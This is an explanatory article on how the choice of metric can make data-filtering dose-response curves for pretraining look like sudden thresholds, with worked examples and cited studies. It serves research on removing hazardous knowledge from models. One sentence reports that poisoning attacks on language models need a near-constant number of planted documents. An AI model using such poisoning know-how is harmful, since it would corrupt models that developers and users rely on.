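# How the choice of metric can create apparent thresholds in data-filtering experiments

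## What is a dose-response curve for filtered training data, and why does its shape matter?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across billions of tokens of text. Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject before pretraining, so that the model learns little or nothing about it. Developers have tried it mainly on knowledge that could help someone do serious harm. At the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to the score expected from guessing.

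No filter catches everything, so a developer needs to know how much text about a filtered subject a model can train on before it learns the subject. To find out, an experimenter can train several models that differ only in how much of that text was left in, test each on the subject, and plot the score against the amount of text. The plot is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. The dose is the amount of text from the removed domain, which is the subject the filter targets, and the response is the model's score on that subject. The experimenter can measure both in several ways, which isn't obvious from the plot.

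### The dose

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons expertise. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strict version of the filter removes every flagged document. The milder version passes flagged documents to a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a document belongs to the removed domain, and removes only those whose probability exceeds a set threshold.

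Such a filter can miss relevant documents or catch harmless ones. Recall is the share of relevant documents that it catches, and precision is the share of caught documents that are relevant. On a test set in which about a third of the documents were relevant, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it caught was harmless. Recall on the open web may well be lower, since the labelled examples were mostly scientific papers and the same knowledge also appears in lectures, news articles and exam questions. Filters that remove more text can also miss documents. The filter in *DETER* (2026), a study of medical knowledge, removes 20% of the corpus, but its classifier can still miss medical documents and leave them in ordinary training. Even small fragments left in the data may matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data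 filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short French phrases scattered through English documents.

The horizontal axis can show several quantities. Filter strictness is the easiest to record because the experimenter sets it, but it has no natural unit. O'Brien and colleagues tried classifier thresholds of 0.5 and 0.0105, where the lower threshold is stricter. Lowering the threshold by a factor of about 48 removed only about two and a half times as many documents in the last stage of training (4.96% against 2.02%).

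The share of the corpus removed has a unit, but much of the text it counts is harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues dropped the classifier from that last stage and filtered with the word list alone, the share of documents removed there rose from 4.96% to 9.36%. Scores on the biology questions moved by less than two and a half points, up in one question format and down in the other. This is weak evidence because there was only one model per setting, but it is consistent with the additional documents removed being mostly irrelevant. Rathi and Radford also found that removing single tokens eliminated as much medical knowledge as removing whole documents, with less damage to knowledge of neighbouring biology. So the share of the corpus removed does not determine how much relevant text is left.

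The residual share, written f, measures the dose more directly. It is the fraction of the removed domain's text that is left after filtering: 1 for an unfiltered corpus, 0 when nothing is left. Sometimes the fraction refers to training targets, the tokens on whose prediction the model trains, because an experimenter can exclude a token from the training signal and still leave it in the text for the model to read. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, used f in both senses, and one of their chess experiments shows how far it can lie from the filter's recall. The skill to be withheld was answering a check. Their filter discarded each game containing a check with probability γ (its recall) and drew a replacement from the same stream of games. Since 94.2% of games contain a check, most replacements did too, and the residual share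 came to

f = (1 − γ) / [0.058 + 0.942 (1 − γ)].

A recall of 90% therefore leaves f at 0.66, and even 99% leaves it at 0.15. The replacement has little effect for a rare subject. The programming language Rust made up 0.22% of the web text in the same study, so a recall of 90% leaves a residual share of about 10%. A filter with 90% recall can be strong or weak, depending on how common the subject is.

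Residual share has its own weakness, because calculating it requires knowing how much relevant text there was before filtering. Marosi and Antal labelled Rust documents by syntax that occurs only in Rust, so a document that discusses the language without such code would go unlabelled and be left out of f. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls relevant text that labelling misses "undiscovered forget data". When f is nominally 0, the training data may therefore still contain a small, unknown dose of relevant text.

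The count of residual documents, or of encounters with a fact, suits experiments on single facts. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) excluded text in which the words of a chosen fact appeared together, then put the fact back at controlled frequencies. When training runs differ in length, the same share of the text gives different counts. With Rust at 0.22% of the text and f at 0.03, a run of one billion tokens contains 66,000 tokens of Rust and a run of three billion contains 198,000. Experiments have to establish whether count or share matters more, and the answer may depend on what the model is learning. For behaviours that an attacker plants in the training data, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents, although the larger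 ones trained on up to 20 times more clean data.

### The response

The vertical axis is easiest to explain by scoring one question with every metric, using invented numbers. Suppose a filter removes astronomy, and three models trained with residual shares of f = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are asked "What gives Mars its red colour?" The reference answer is "iron oxide dust", which for simplicity counts as three tokens. The unfiltered model (f = 1) gives these tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole answer is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.504. The three probabilities are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50 for the model at f = 0.1, and 0.12, 0.60 and 0.40 for the model at f = 0.01.

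Exact match scores an answer 1 if it matches the reference token for token, and 0 otherwise. A model that always writes its most probable next token produces "iron oxide dust" at f = 1. Suppose that at f = 0.1, "rust" has a probability of 0.35 as the first word, just ahead of "iron". The model writes "rust" and scores 0, although a human marker would probably have accepted it.

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model ranks the correct option first. The prompt here lists four options: iron oxide dust, volcanic ash, copper salts and red algae, so chance accuracy is 25%. The model at f = 0.01 might assign a probability of 0.31 to the correct option and 0.27 to the next best, which is enough for full credit.

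In cloze scoring, the model doesn't see the answer options. The experimenter scores each one separately as a continuation of the question and picks the most likely. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the experimenter divides the logarithm of that probability by the number of tokens to avoid penalizing long answers. Each question is still marked right or wrong. At f = 0.01, the correct answer, "iron oxide dust", averages −1.18 per token, so the model gets the question wrong if "volcanic ash" averages −1.05. O'Brien and colleagues consider this format harder than ordinary multiple choice because the model cannot compare the options.

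The remaining measures are continuous. Answer log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer text, and its negative is often called task loss. Log odds, or logit, is ln(p/(1 − p)). It differs from the log-likelihood mainly when p is near 1, where the log-likelihood approaches its ceiling of 0. A rise in p from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the log-likelihood but 2.40 to the log odds, and a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers the log odds by the same amount.

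Held-out loss is the average prediction error per token, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), on text that the model did not train on. It is used more for running text than for questions. Over the three answer tokens alone, it equals the negative log-likelihood divided by three. In a whole article about Mars, most tokens are ordinary words that any model predicts about equally well, and they dilute the difference between models. Rathi and Radford tried to limit this dilution by removing unrelated tokens from their medical test articles.

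| Score on the Mars question | f = 1 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloze scoring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the full answer | 0.504 | 0.120 | 0.029 |
| Answer log-likelihood | −0.69 | −2.12 | −3.55 |
| Log odds | 0.02 | −1.99 | −3.52 |
| Loss per answer token (nats) | 0.23 | 0.71 | 1.18 |

Each metric scores the same models on this one question. Exact match falls to zero at the first cut, cloze scoring falls to zero at the second, and multiple choice never reaches zero. The log-likelihood drops by about 1.43 at each cut.

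A continuous score is not always more useful than exact match. Both measure only one wording of the answer, and a developer can learn little from a log-likelihood of −2.12 without knowing how it relates to what the model writes. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a study of how often a model must see a fact to learn it, set a target of 0.08 for a probability-based score after preliminary runs that compared such scores with the model's ability to generate correct answers.

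### Three shapes and what they would mean

If the decline is gradual, each reduction in the dose removes some of the model's knowledge, and no point on the curve marks a safe amount of residual text. A developer has to decide how much knowledge is tolerable and read the matching f off the curve, and any improvement to the filter reduces the model's knowledge a little further.

In a threshold collapse, by contrast, the score hardly moves over a wide range of doses and then falls within a narrow one. A developer could set the filter just past the threshold and keep the harmless text that a stricter setting would remove. This would be risky, because a small overestimate of the filter's recall could leave the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

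A plateau appears when the score declines and then levels off well above ignorance, because the rest of the corpus teaches part of the subject. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurs. At the first check of an unfamiliar game, these models still ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for models with full training. Ranking legal replies is only part of the skill, but on that part a residual share of zero bought almost nothing. A claim of safety that rests on f alone fails in such a case, however good the filter. (A curve that flattens at the chance level is another matter, since the test may have no room left to fall.)

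The scale of the horizontal axis can also change how the curve looks. The log-likelihoods in the table fall by the same amount for each tenfold cut in f, so they form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the first step takes up nine tenths of the plot and the second fits in a narrow strip next to zero, where it looks like a sudden drop. The models are the same in both plots, so anyone who claims a threshold has to say on which scale it appears.

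Mistaking a gradual decline for a collapse can lead a developer to overestimate either how safe a filter makes a model or how much useful knowledge it removes. Someone who saw only the exact-match row might conclude that leaving in a tenth of the astronomy text is safe. But if a model gives the full answer a probability of 0.12 and samples its answers in proportion to their probability, it will produce that answer at least once in ten attempts about 72% of the time. The opposite error can occur when a filter aimed at medicine also removes some biology text that the developer wants to keep. If a biology score suddenly drops to zero, the developer may loosen or abandon a filter that in fact did modest and steady damage. Which error matters more depends on the filter. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the bioweapons-proxy experiments, identifies underfiltering, which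 a false safe level can cause, as the more common concern, after finding that removing about 10% of the training documents did little harm to most general benchmarks.

An apparent threshold is a sudden drop in a score that disappears when the same models are scored on a continuous scale. A real threshold remains under continuous measures because it is a sudden change in what the models have learned. Both can produce the same plot of exact match against residual share, so that plot alone can't show whether a sharp drop comes from the models or from the scoring rule. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility, which they did not observe, that sufficiently large models might learn dangerous capabilities from a few samples that the filter misses. Such a model could have a real threshold at a very low dose.

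## How can exact match turn a gradual decline into a collapse?

The idea that exact match can create a threshold comes from a dispute about model size. The same mathematics applies to data filtering, but some of its assumptions are less likely to hold for residual share than for model size.

### The dispute about model size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Adding three-digit numbers is a typical case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

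*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities come from the metric. According to the paper, the probability of getting a single token right rises smoothly as models grow, but a metric that requires a whole string of correct tokens turns this into a sharp rise. The rise can look even sharper when a test has too few questions to distinguish a small score from zero, or when a plot includes too few large models to show the points between failure and success.

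Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the correct answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. Since the outputs were the same, only the scoring could explain the difference. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

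For models they could not query, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence on any task. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a hand-annotated list of emergent abilities. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under multiple-choice accuracy that disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. The researchers also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image classifiers whose accuracy rose smoothly with size, by counting a success only when a classifier got several images right together.

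The arithmetic experiment is the most direct of these tests, but it covers only two tasks. Berti and colleagues also object to its continuous score, token edit distance, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is wrong by 7,000 but has an edit distance of only one token. Edit distance could therefore improve smoothly because the outputs look more like the answer, without much improvement in arithmetic. They also object to the BIG-Bench count, which required the gap between the best and worst score to be over 100 times the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a ratio of only 8.5, so the count would have missed a jump that most readers would see. Since then, the dispute has moved to which jumps remain under continuous scores and whether a jump depends on the random seed of the training run. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language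 Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps that remain under continuous scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

### Sampled answers

To apply the argument to filtering, replace model size with residual share. Suppose that several models differ only in f, and that each one samples its answers, writing every token with the probability that it assigns to it. The reference answer has L tokens. As with "iron oxide dust", the probability of producing it is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. If all of these equal p, then

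P(exact match) = p × p × … × p = p^L.

For a single question, this step doesn't require the tokens to be independent, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence between them. Schaeffer and colleagues used one per-token error rate for the whole task, so they had to assume independence, an assumption they acknowledged is false.

The logarithm of p^L is L ln p, which is the answer log-likelihood. So for one question, the expected exact-match score under sampling and the log-likelihood contain the same information on different scales. The table illustrates this for five models, using invented residual shares and per-token probabilities. The last column is for the five-token answer.

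| Residual share f | p per token | Exact match, 2 tokens | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Answer log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 60% | −0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 81% | 59% | 35% | −0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 64% | 33% | 11% | −1.12 |
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | −2.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 16% | 1% | 0.01% | −4.58 |

At f = 0.03, the model still gives each correct token a probability of 0.60, but it produces the full five-token answer only 8% of the time. On a plot of exact match, its knowledge of the subject seems almost gone. The final cut, to f = 0.01, lowers exact match by only 7 percentage points, so the decline appears to be already over. But that cut lowers log-likelihood by 2.03 nats, the largest drop of any cut, while the first cut lowers exact match by 18 points and log-likelihood by only 0.27 nats. An experimenter who trained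 models only at f = 1, 0.03 and 0.01 would see scores of 77%, 8% and 1%, and could easily conclude that there is a threshold below full exposure.

This apparent threshold depends on the length of the answer. If the experimenter counts a subject as known when exact match is above 50%, interpolation in the table puts the threshold at a residual share of about 0.02 for one-token answers, 0.2 for five tokens and 0.7 for ten, even though the models are the same. A developer using questions with ten-token answers might think that removing a third of the relevant text is enough, while one using questions with one-token answers would think that about 98% has to be removed.

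A power law makes the relation between length and threshold explicit. In the table, the loss per token, −ln p, roughly doubles with each cut. Suppose that it follows a·f^(−α) exactly, where a is the loss per token of the unfiltered model and α determines how fast the loss grows as f shrinks. Then

P(exact match) = exp(−L·a·f^(−α)),

and the score crosses 50% at

f₅₀ = (L·a / ln 2)^(1/α).

The crossing point is proportional to L^(1/α). With α = 0.6, which roughly fits the table, an answer five times as long reaches 50% at a residual share about 14 times as high. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) obtains the same exponent for model scale. When all k fields of an answer must be correct, the score reaches a given level at about k^(1/α) times the scale needed for a single field. In the paper's experiments on trained models, scores rose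 gradually on single-field answers but jumped on answers with several fields.

In the formula, L only multiplies a, so a longer answer shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. Whatever the length, the loss per token has to grow by a factor of about 22 for exact match to fall from 90% to 10%. With α = 0.6, that takes a 170-fold cut in the residual share, so the decline is gradual. Exact match makes it look like a collapse mainly because length moves the steep part of the curve into the range of doses that the experiment covers and pushes the rest of the curve close to zero.

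Suppose instead that exact match on one sampled question falls from 90% to 10% when f is halved. The log-likelihood must then have fallen from −0.11 to −2.30, so the drop remains after taking the logarithm. If the log-likelihood hardly changed at neighbouring doses, the models really did change abruptly.

The average score across questions need not follow p^L, even when the score on each question does. Suppose that a model gives every token a probability of 1 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half. The average per-token probability is 0.8, for which the table gives 33%, but the model's actual score is 54%, the average of 100% and 8%. A researcher who calculates expected exact match from the average token probability can therefore overstate the collapse.

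### Greedy answers

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. The p^L formula doesn't apply to them. If the correct token has a probability of 0.60 at every position, no other token can have more than 0.40, so the model always writes the correct answer and scores 100% on exact match, compared with 8% under sampling. Even at p = 0.40, the model answers correctly as long as no wrong token has a higher probability. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes the expected success rate under sampling from the outcome of a single greedy generation because they transform the model's distribution over answers differently.

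Under greedy decoding, an answer becomes wrong when a wrong token becomes more probable than the reference token at any position. The margin at each position is the log-probability of the reference token minus that of its strongest competitor. Let Z be the smallest margin in the whole answer. The model produces the reference answer if Z is above zero and fails if Z is below zero. In the Mars example, the unfiltered model gave "iron" a probability of 0.70, so no other first word could have more than 0.30, and Z was at least 0.85. At f = 0.1, "rust" had a probability of 0.35 and "iron" had 0.30, so Z was −0.15 or lower. The score fell from 1 to 0, as it would have if Z had moved only from 0.01 to −0.01.

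Over a whole test, the average score is the share of questions with a latent score above the cut-off t:

exact-match score = P(Z > t).

Here t is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same expression for any benchmark that converts a continuous score into success or failure. If Z falls steadily as the residual share shrinks, each question still switches from success to failure at a single dose. The average collapses only if most questions switch at about the same dose, so they must be similar in difficulty.

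The next table shows how much this matters. Suppose Z averages 3 at f = 1 and falls by 2 on every question with each tenfold cut in f. The questions' starting values of Z follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the uniform test and 3 on the mixed test.

| Residual share f | Average Z | Uniform test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 98% | 63% |
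| 0.01 | −1 | 2% | 37% |
| 0.001 | −3 | 0% | 16% |

Although the underlying decline is identical, the score on the uniform test falls 96 points in one step, while the score on the mixed test never falls more than 26. Four-digit sums probably resemble the uniform test, since each demands the same kind of work. An exam on medicine or biology would normally be closer to the mixed test, because some of the facts it covers appear in thousands of documents and others in only a handful. A steep drop in greedy exact match on such an exam is therefore harder to attribute to the scoring rule than the same drop on a set of near-identical questions. Zhao warns that benchmarks often combine an easy set and a hard set. Under greedy scoring, such a benchmark could show two separate drops with a flat stretch between them.

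Answer length matters here too, though its effect is less predictable than under sampling. Each additional token is another place where a competing token can outrank the correct one, so Z can only stay the same or fall as an answer gets longer. How much it falls depends on how difficult the additional tokens are.

### What carries over to filtering

Both formulas apply to anything that lowers the probability of the correct tokens, including removing text. Different causes change those probabilities in different ways.

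A larger model is usually better at everything, including grammar, following a question's format and the subject itself. Filtering mainly affects one domain and leaves general ability roughly unchanged, provided the filter removes little other text. Marosi and Antal checked this in their chess models by comparing them at the same background loss, the prediction error on held-out positions outside the withheld targets. When they kept only 10% of the targets in which a player answers a check, a small model had to improve by another 0.40 nats on the rest of chess to reach the same competence. When they instead removed an equal density of random targets, the model needed no extra improvement. A dose-response curve from a filtering experiment therefore isolates the effect of the subject's own text better than a curve over model sizes.

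This difference also weakens the effect of answer length. Every digit of a sum takes some calculation, whereas a factual answer often has one word that requires most of the knowledge, and much of the rest can be predicted from ordinary language. When f falls from 1 to 0.01 in the Mars example, the probability of "iron" drops from 0.70 to 0.12, but that of "oxide" only from 0.90 to 0.60 and that of "dust" from 0.80 to 0.40. The log-likelihood of the three-token answer falls by 2.86 nats, of which the first word accounts for 1.76, or about three fifths. The effective exponent in p^L is therefore closer to the number of tokens that depend on the removed domain than to the total number of tokens in the answer. A ten-token answer with one decisive word behaves more like a one-token answer. Exact match is therefore probably less likely to create a false threshold for short facts than it was for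 GPT-3's arithmetic, and more likely to do so for code or a long procedure in which many steps depend on the missing text.

The lower end of the curve also differs, because a very small model may lack a skill entirely, whereas a filtered model keeps whatever the rest of the corpus taught it. If a model trained on none of the removed domain's text still gives each correct token a probability of 0.40, its exact match on five-token answers levels off at about 1%. That would look like a complete collapse, although the model might need only a little more information to answer correctly.

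The argument's weakest assumption is that the log-likelihood changes smoothly with the dose. For model size, Schaeffer and colleagues could point to scaling laws, the finding that test loss falls as a power law as models grow, though a smooth average loss doesn't guarantee a smooth loss on the answers to one task. No equally well-established law exists for residual share. Marosi and Antal found that the log odds of a legal reply to check varied smoothly with f, but another subject might behave differently. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment with synthetic biographies in which models memorized almost nothing below a critical share of the training mix, and the jump still appeared in validation loss.

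Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore shows that a threshold in exact match can be an artifact, but not that any particular threshold is one. They conclude that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they do not rule out real ones. Suppose that p stayed at 0.95 from f = 1 down to f = 0.11, then dropped to 0.40 by f = 0.09 and stayed there. Exact match on a five-token answer would be 77% at f = 1 and 1% at f = 0.01, the same as at the two ends of the first table. In that table, the log-likelihood declines in steps of at most about 2 nats, spread over a hundredfold cut in the residual share. In this example, it falls by more than 4 nats between two neighbouring doses, so a developer who dismissed the collapse as a scoring artifact would be wrong.

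## What does multiple-choice accuracy hide or exaggerate?

Multiple-choice tests avoid the length problem of exact match, because the model only has to rank the correct option above the others rather than write the answer. The score then also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and removing a subject from the training text changes those too.

### From log-probability to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, asked why benchmark scores are hard to predict from model size when loss on ordinary text is easy to predict. Three of them had written the 2023 paper on emergent abilities. They followed the calculation of accuracy from its starting point, the log-probability of the correct option's text:

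log-probability → probability → share of the probability of all options → right or wrong.

Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.02 and three wrong options have 0.005 each. These values are small because the model also assigns probability to text other than the four options. The log-probability of the correct option is −3.91. Dividing 0.02 by the sum of the four probabilities, 0.035, gives a normalized probability of 0.57. The correct option is the most probable of the four, so accuracy is 1.

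Converting log-probability to probability loses no information on a single question, because taking the logarithm reverses it. The conversion matters when averaging over questions. A fall from 0.02 to 0.002 is a drop of 2.3 nats in log-probability but only 0.018 in probability, so further drops on questions where the correct answer already had a low probability hardly affect the average probability.

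Normalization keeps only the ratios between the options' probabilities. The correct option can have a normalized probability of 0.57 whether the model gave it 0.02 or 0.00002, provided the wrong options' probabilities scale by the same factor. Accuracy then records only which option has the highest probability. A correct option with a normalized probability above 0.5 always counts as right, but one at 0.4 counts as right if the other three options have 0.2 each and wrong if one of them has 0.6.

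To measure the damage, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues used five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters, many of them saved at several points in training, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models of one family. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is their main illustration. Under log-probability, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of its questions. Converting to probabilities left rank correlations unchanged, but after normalization only about 40% of questions exceeded 0.75, and accuracy lowered the correlations further. The same ordering of metrics held in at least 82% to 90% of their comparisons, depending on the type of correlation. (The Brier score, although continuous, did no better than the normalized probability it is based on.)

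The researchers attribute the loss to the wrong options. More compute raises the probability of the correct option fairly steadily, but the probabilities of particular wrong options fluctuate, and accuracy depends on whether any of them exceeds that of the correct option. These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them was close to being the most probable.

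That experiment varied compute rather than residual share, and its models are old and small by current standards. Later work confirms that benchmark scores are irregular, but findings differ on how often. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores followed a linear trend closely in only 39% of cases. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when training conditions are controlled. A filtering experiment whose models differ only in f meets that condition, so its accuracy curve may be more regular than one drawn through unrelated models.

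*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates a loss and an average probability from the correct option alone, and cloze accuracy from all the options. In a filtering experiment, comparing these scores can show whether the wrong options are influencing the result.

### When wrong options fall too

The wrong options in an exam are usually terms from the same subject as the right one. A model that has read little astronomy will therefore give a low probability to the correct answer, "Saturn", and also to a wrong one, "Neptune". Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues observed that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute grew. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

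The next table starts from the example above and lowers the correct option tenfold in every case.

| Case | Correct option | Each wrong option | Normalized probability | Change in log-likelihood (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.57 | – | right |
| All options fall tenfold | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.57 | −2.3 | right |
| Wrong options fall fivefold | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.40 | −2.3 | right |
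| Only the correct option falls | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.12 | −2.3 | wrong |

If the probabilities of all four options fall by the same factor, accuracy hides the whole loss. If only the correct option's probability falls, accuracy on that question drops from 1 to 0 at a single point, and most of the decline doesn't affect it. The answer flips when the correct option falls below the most likely wrong option, at 0.005, so a fall from 0.0051 to 0.0049, or 0.04 nats, is enough.

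A simple model shows how far this can move an apparent threshold. Let the probability of the correct option be proportional to f and that of each wrong option to f^β. If β is 0, the filter doesn't affect the wrong options; if β is 1, they fall as fast as the correct one. Let R be the ratio of the correct option to each wrong one before filtering. At residual share f the ratio is R·f^(1−β), so the answer flips at

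f = R^(−1/(1−β)).

In the example R is 4. The flip comes at f = 0.25 for β = 0, at about 0.06 for β = 0.5 and at about 0.001 for β = 0.8. For β = 1 it never comes. The log-likelihood of the correct option follows the same line in all four cases, losing 2.3 nats with each tenfold cut. (The last case can't continue down to f = 0, where only the rest of the corpus could favour the correct option.)

Two questions in one astronomy exam could have quite different values of β. If the question is which planet Titan orbits and the options are four planets, a filter on astronomy probably weakens all four. In the earlier question about the colour of Mars, the wrong options "copper salts" and "red algae" appear mostly in chemistry and biology texts, which the filter leaves in. The Mars question would then flip at a higher residual share, even if the model had lost the same amount about the two correct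 answers. Across a whole exam, such differences spread the flips over many doses, as differences in difficulty do under greedy exact match.

Filtering raises multiple-choice accuracy when it lowers the probability of the wrong options more than that of the correct one. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on BLiMP, an established grammar test made up of sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The paper compares small GPT-2-type models trained with and without sentences containing words such as "ever" and "anymore", which normally need a negative or similar context. In some pairs, only the ungrammatical sentence contains the removed word, as in "Many skateboards ever roll". A model that has never seen "ever" gives that sentence a very low probability and passes without knowing the rule.

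Filtering raised accuracy on BLiMP's 7,000 pairs for this phenomenon from 39.0% to 51.5% in models trained on 68 million tokens, and from 47.3% to 63.0% in models trained on 130 million. At 5.6 billion tokens, the filtered and unfiltered models both scored about 72%. The researchers therefore used another set of 100 pairs, which avoided these contrasts. On that set, filtering lowered accuracy at every training size, including a fall from 86% to 54% at 5.6 billion tokens. The exact figures are uncertain with only 100 pairs, but the drop is large. Someone who saw only the first test would have concluded that filtering did no harm at 5.6 billion tokens.

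### Facts lost and gained on BEAR

Sindlinger and colleagues also filtered factual knowledge, which is closer to what developers want to remove. They used BEAR, a test of 7,731 facts that each link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact, the model ranks 5 to 60 candidate answers by likelihood in each of three differently worded sentences. The researchers counted a fact as learned only if the correct answer came first in all three. They trained one model on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text from Common Corpus and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They analyzed only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

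The researchers then trained a counterpart to each model from scratch on filtered data. For every such fact that the original model had learned, they deleted all the sentences they could find that mentioned both entities. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity was so common (30,000 mentions or more) that removing it would have changed the corpus as a whole. The filter removed 0.61% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.20% of those in Wikipedia.

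| Result on BEAR | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Right in both models | 61 | 398 |
| Lost after filtering | 52 | 261 |
| Gained after filtering | 30 | 158 |
| Wrong in both models | 458 | 2,404 |
| Accuracy before filtering | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 15.1% | 17.3% |

The fall of about three points in accuracy understates how many individual facts the filtered models lost. The original Wikipedia model had learned 659 facts, and the filtered version lost 40% of them. The Common Corpus model lost 46%. In both cases, gains on other facts offset about three fifths of the losses in the overall score. The filter had not targeted those other facts, since it removed text only for facts that the original model got right.

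Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between answers. Every capital is a candidate in every question about capitals. Removing sentences about Warsaw lowers the score of "Warsaw" when the question is about the Czech Republic, so "Prague" can score highest even if the model has learned nothing new about Prague. This explanation is plausible and matches the mechanism in the grammar test, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because there was one training run per setting and the original and filtered models saw their data in different orders. Any retraining would switch some borderline answers between right and wrong. If retraining noise explained all 158 gains on Wikipedia, it could explain a similar number of the 261 losses. Comparing the log-likelihood of the correct answers on the gained facts would help test for interference, under which it need not have risen.

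The result also depends on how the researchers compared answers of different lengths. The figures above rank candidates by the log-probability of the whole sentence, which favours short answers. When the researchers divided the log-probability by the sentence's length, accuracy on the same Wikipedia facts was 7.9% before filtering and 7.1% after. On Common Corpus it rose from 7.4% to 8.9%, so the filter seemed to have improved the model's knowledge of the facts it was meant to remove. The rise is nine facts out of 601 and may be noise. Correcting for length also introduces bias, because the correction depends on how the tokenizer splits names.

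*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compares four ways of correcting cloze scores and recommends different ones for different benchmarks. One corrects for words that are unlikely in any context by comparing an answer's probability after the question with its probability after only the word "Answer:". In a filtering experiment, this correction would probably also remove part of the filter's effect, because a filter that makes "Saturn" rarer lowers both probabilities. The corrected score measures only how much the question changes the answer's probability, which may be what the experimenter wants to measure, but is a narrower quantity than the answer's log-likelihood.

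### The floor at chance

BEAR's strict scoring puts chance at 0.1% or less. An ordinary test with four options has a floor at 25%, and the accuracy curve flattens as it approaches that level, whether or not the model's knowledge is still declining. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of models' intuitions about machine-learning training, uses a simple formula for this. If a model is certain of the answer to a share a of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy with k options is

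accuracy ≈ a + (1 − a)/k.

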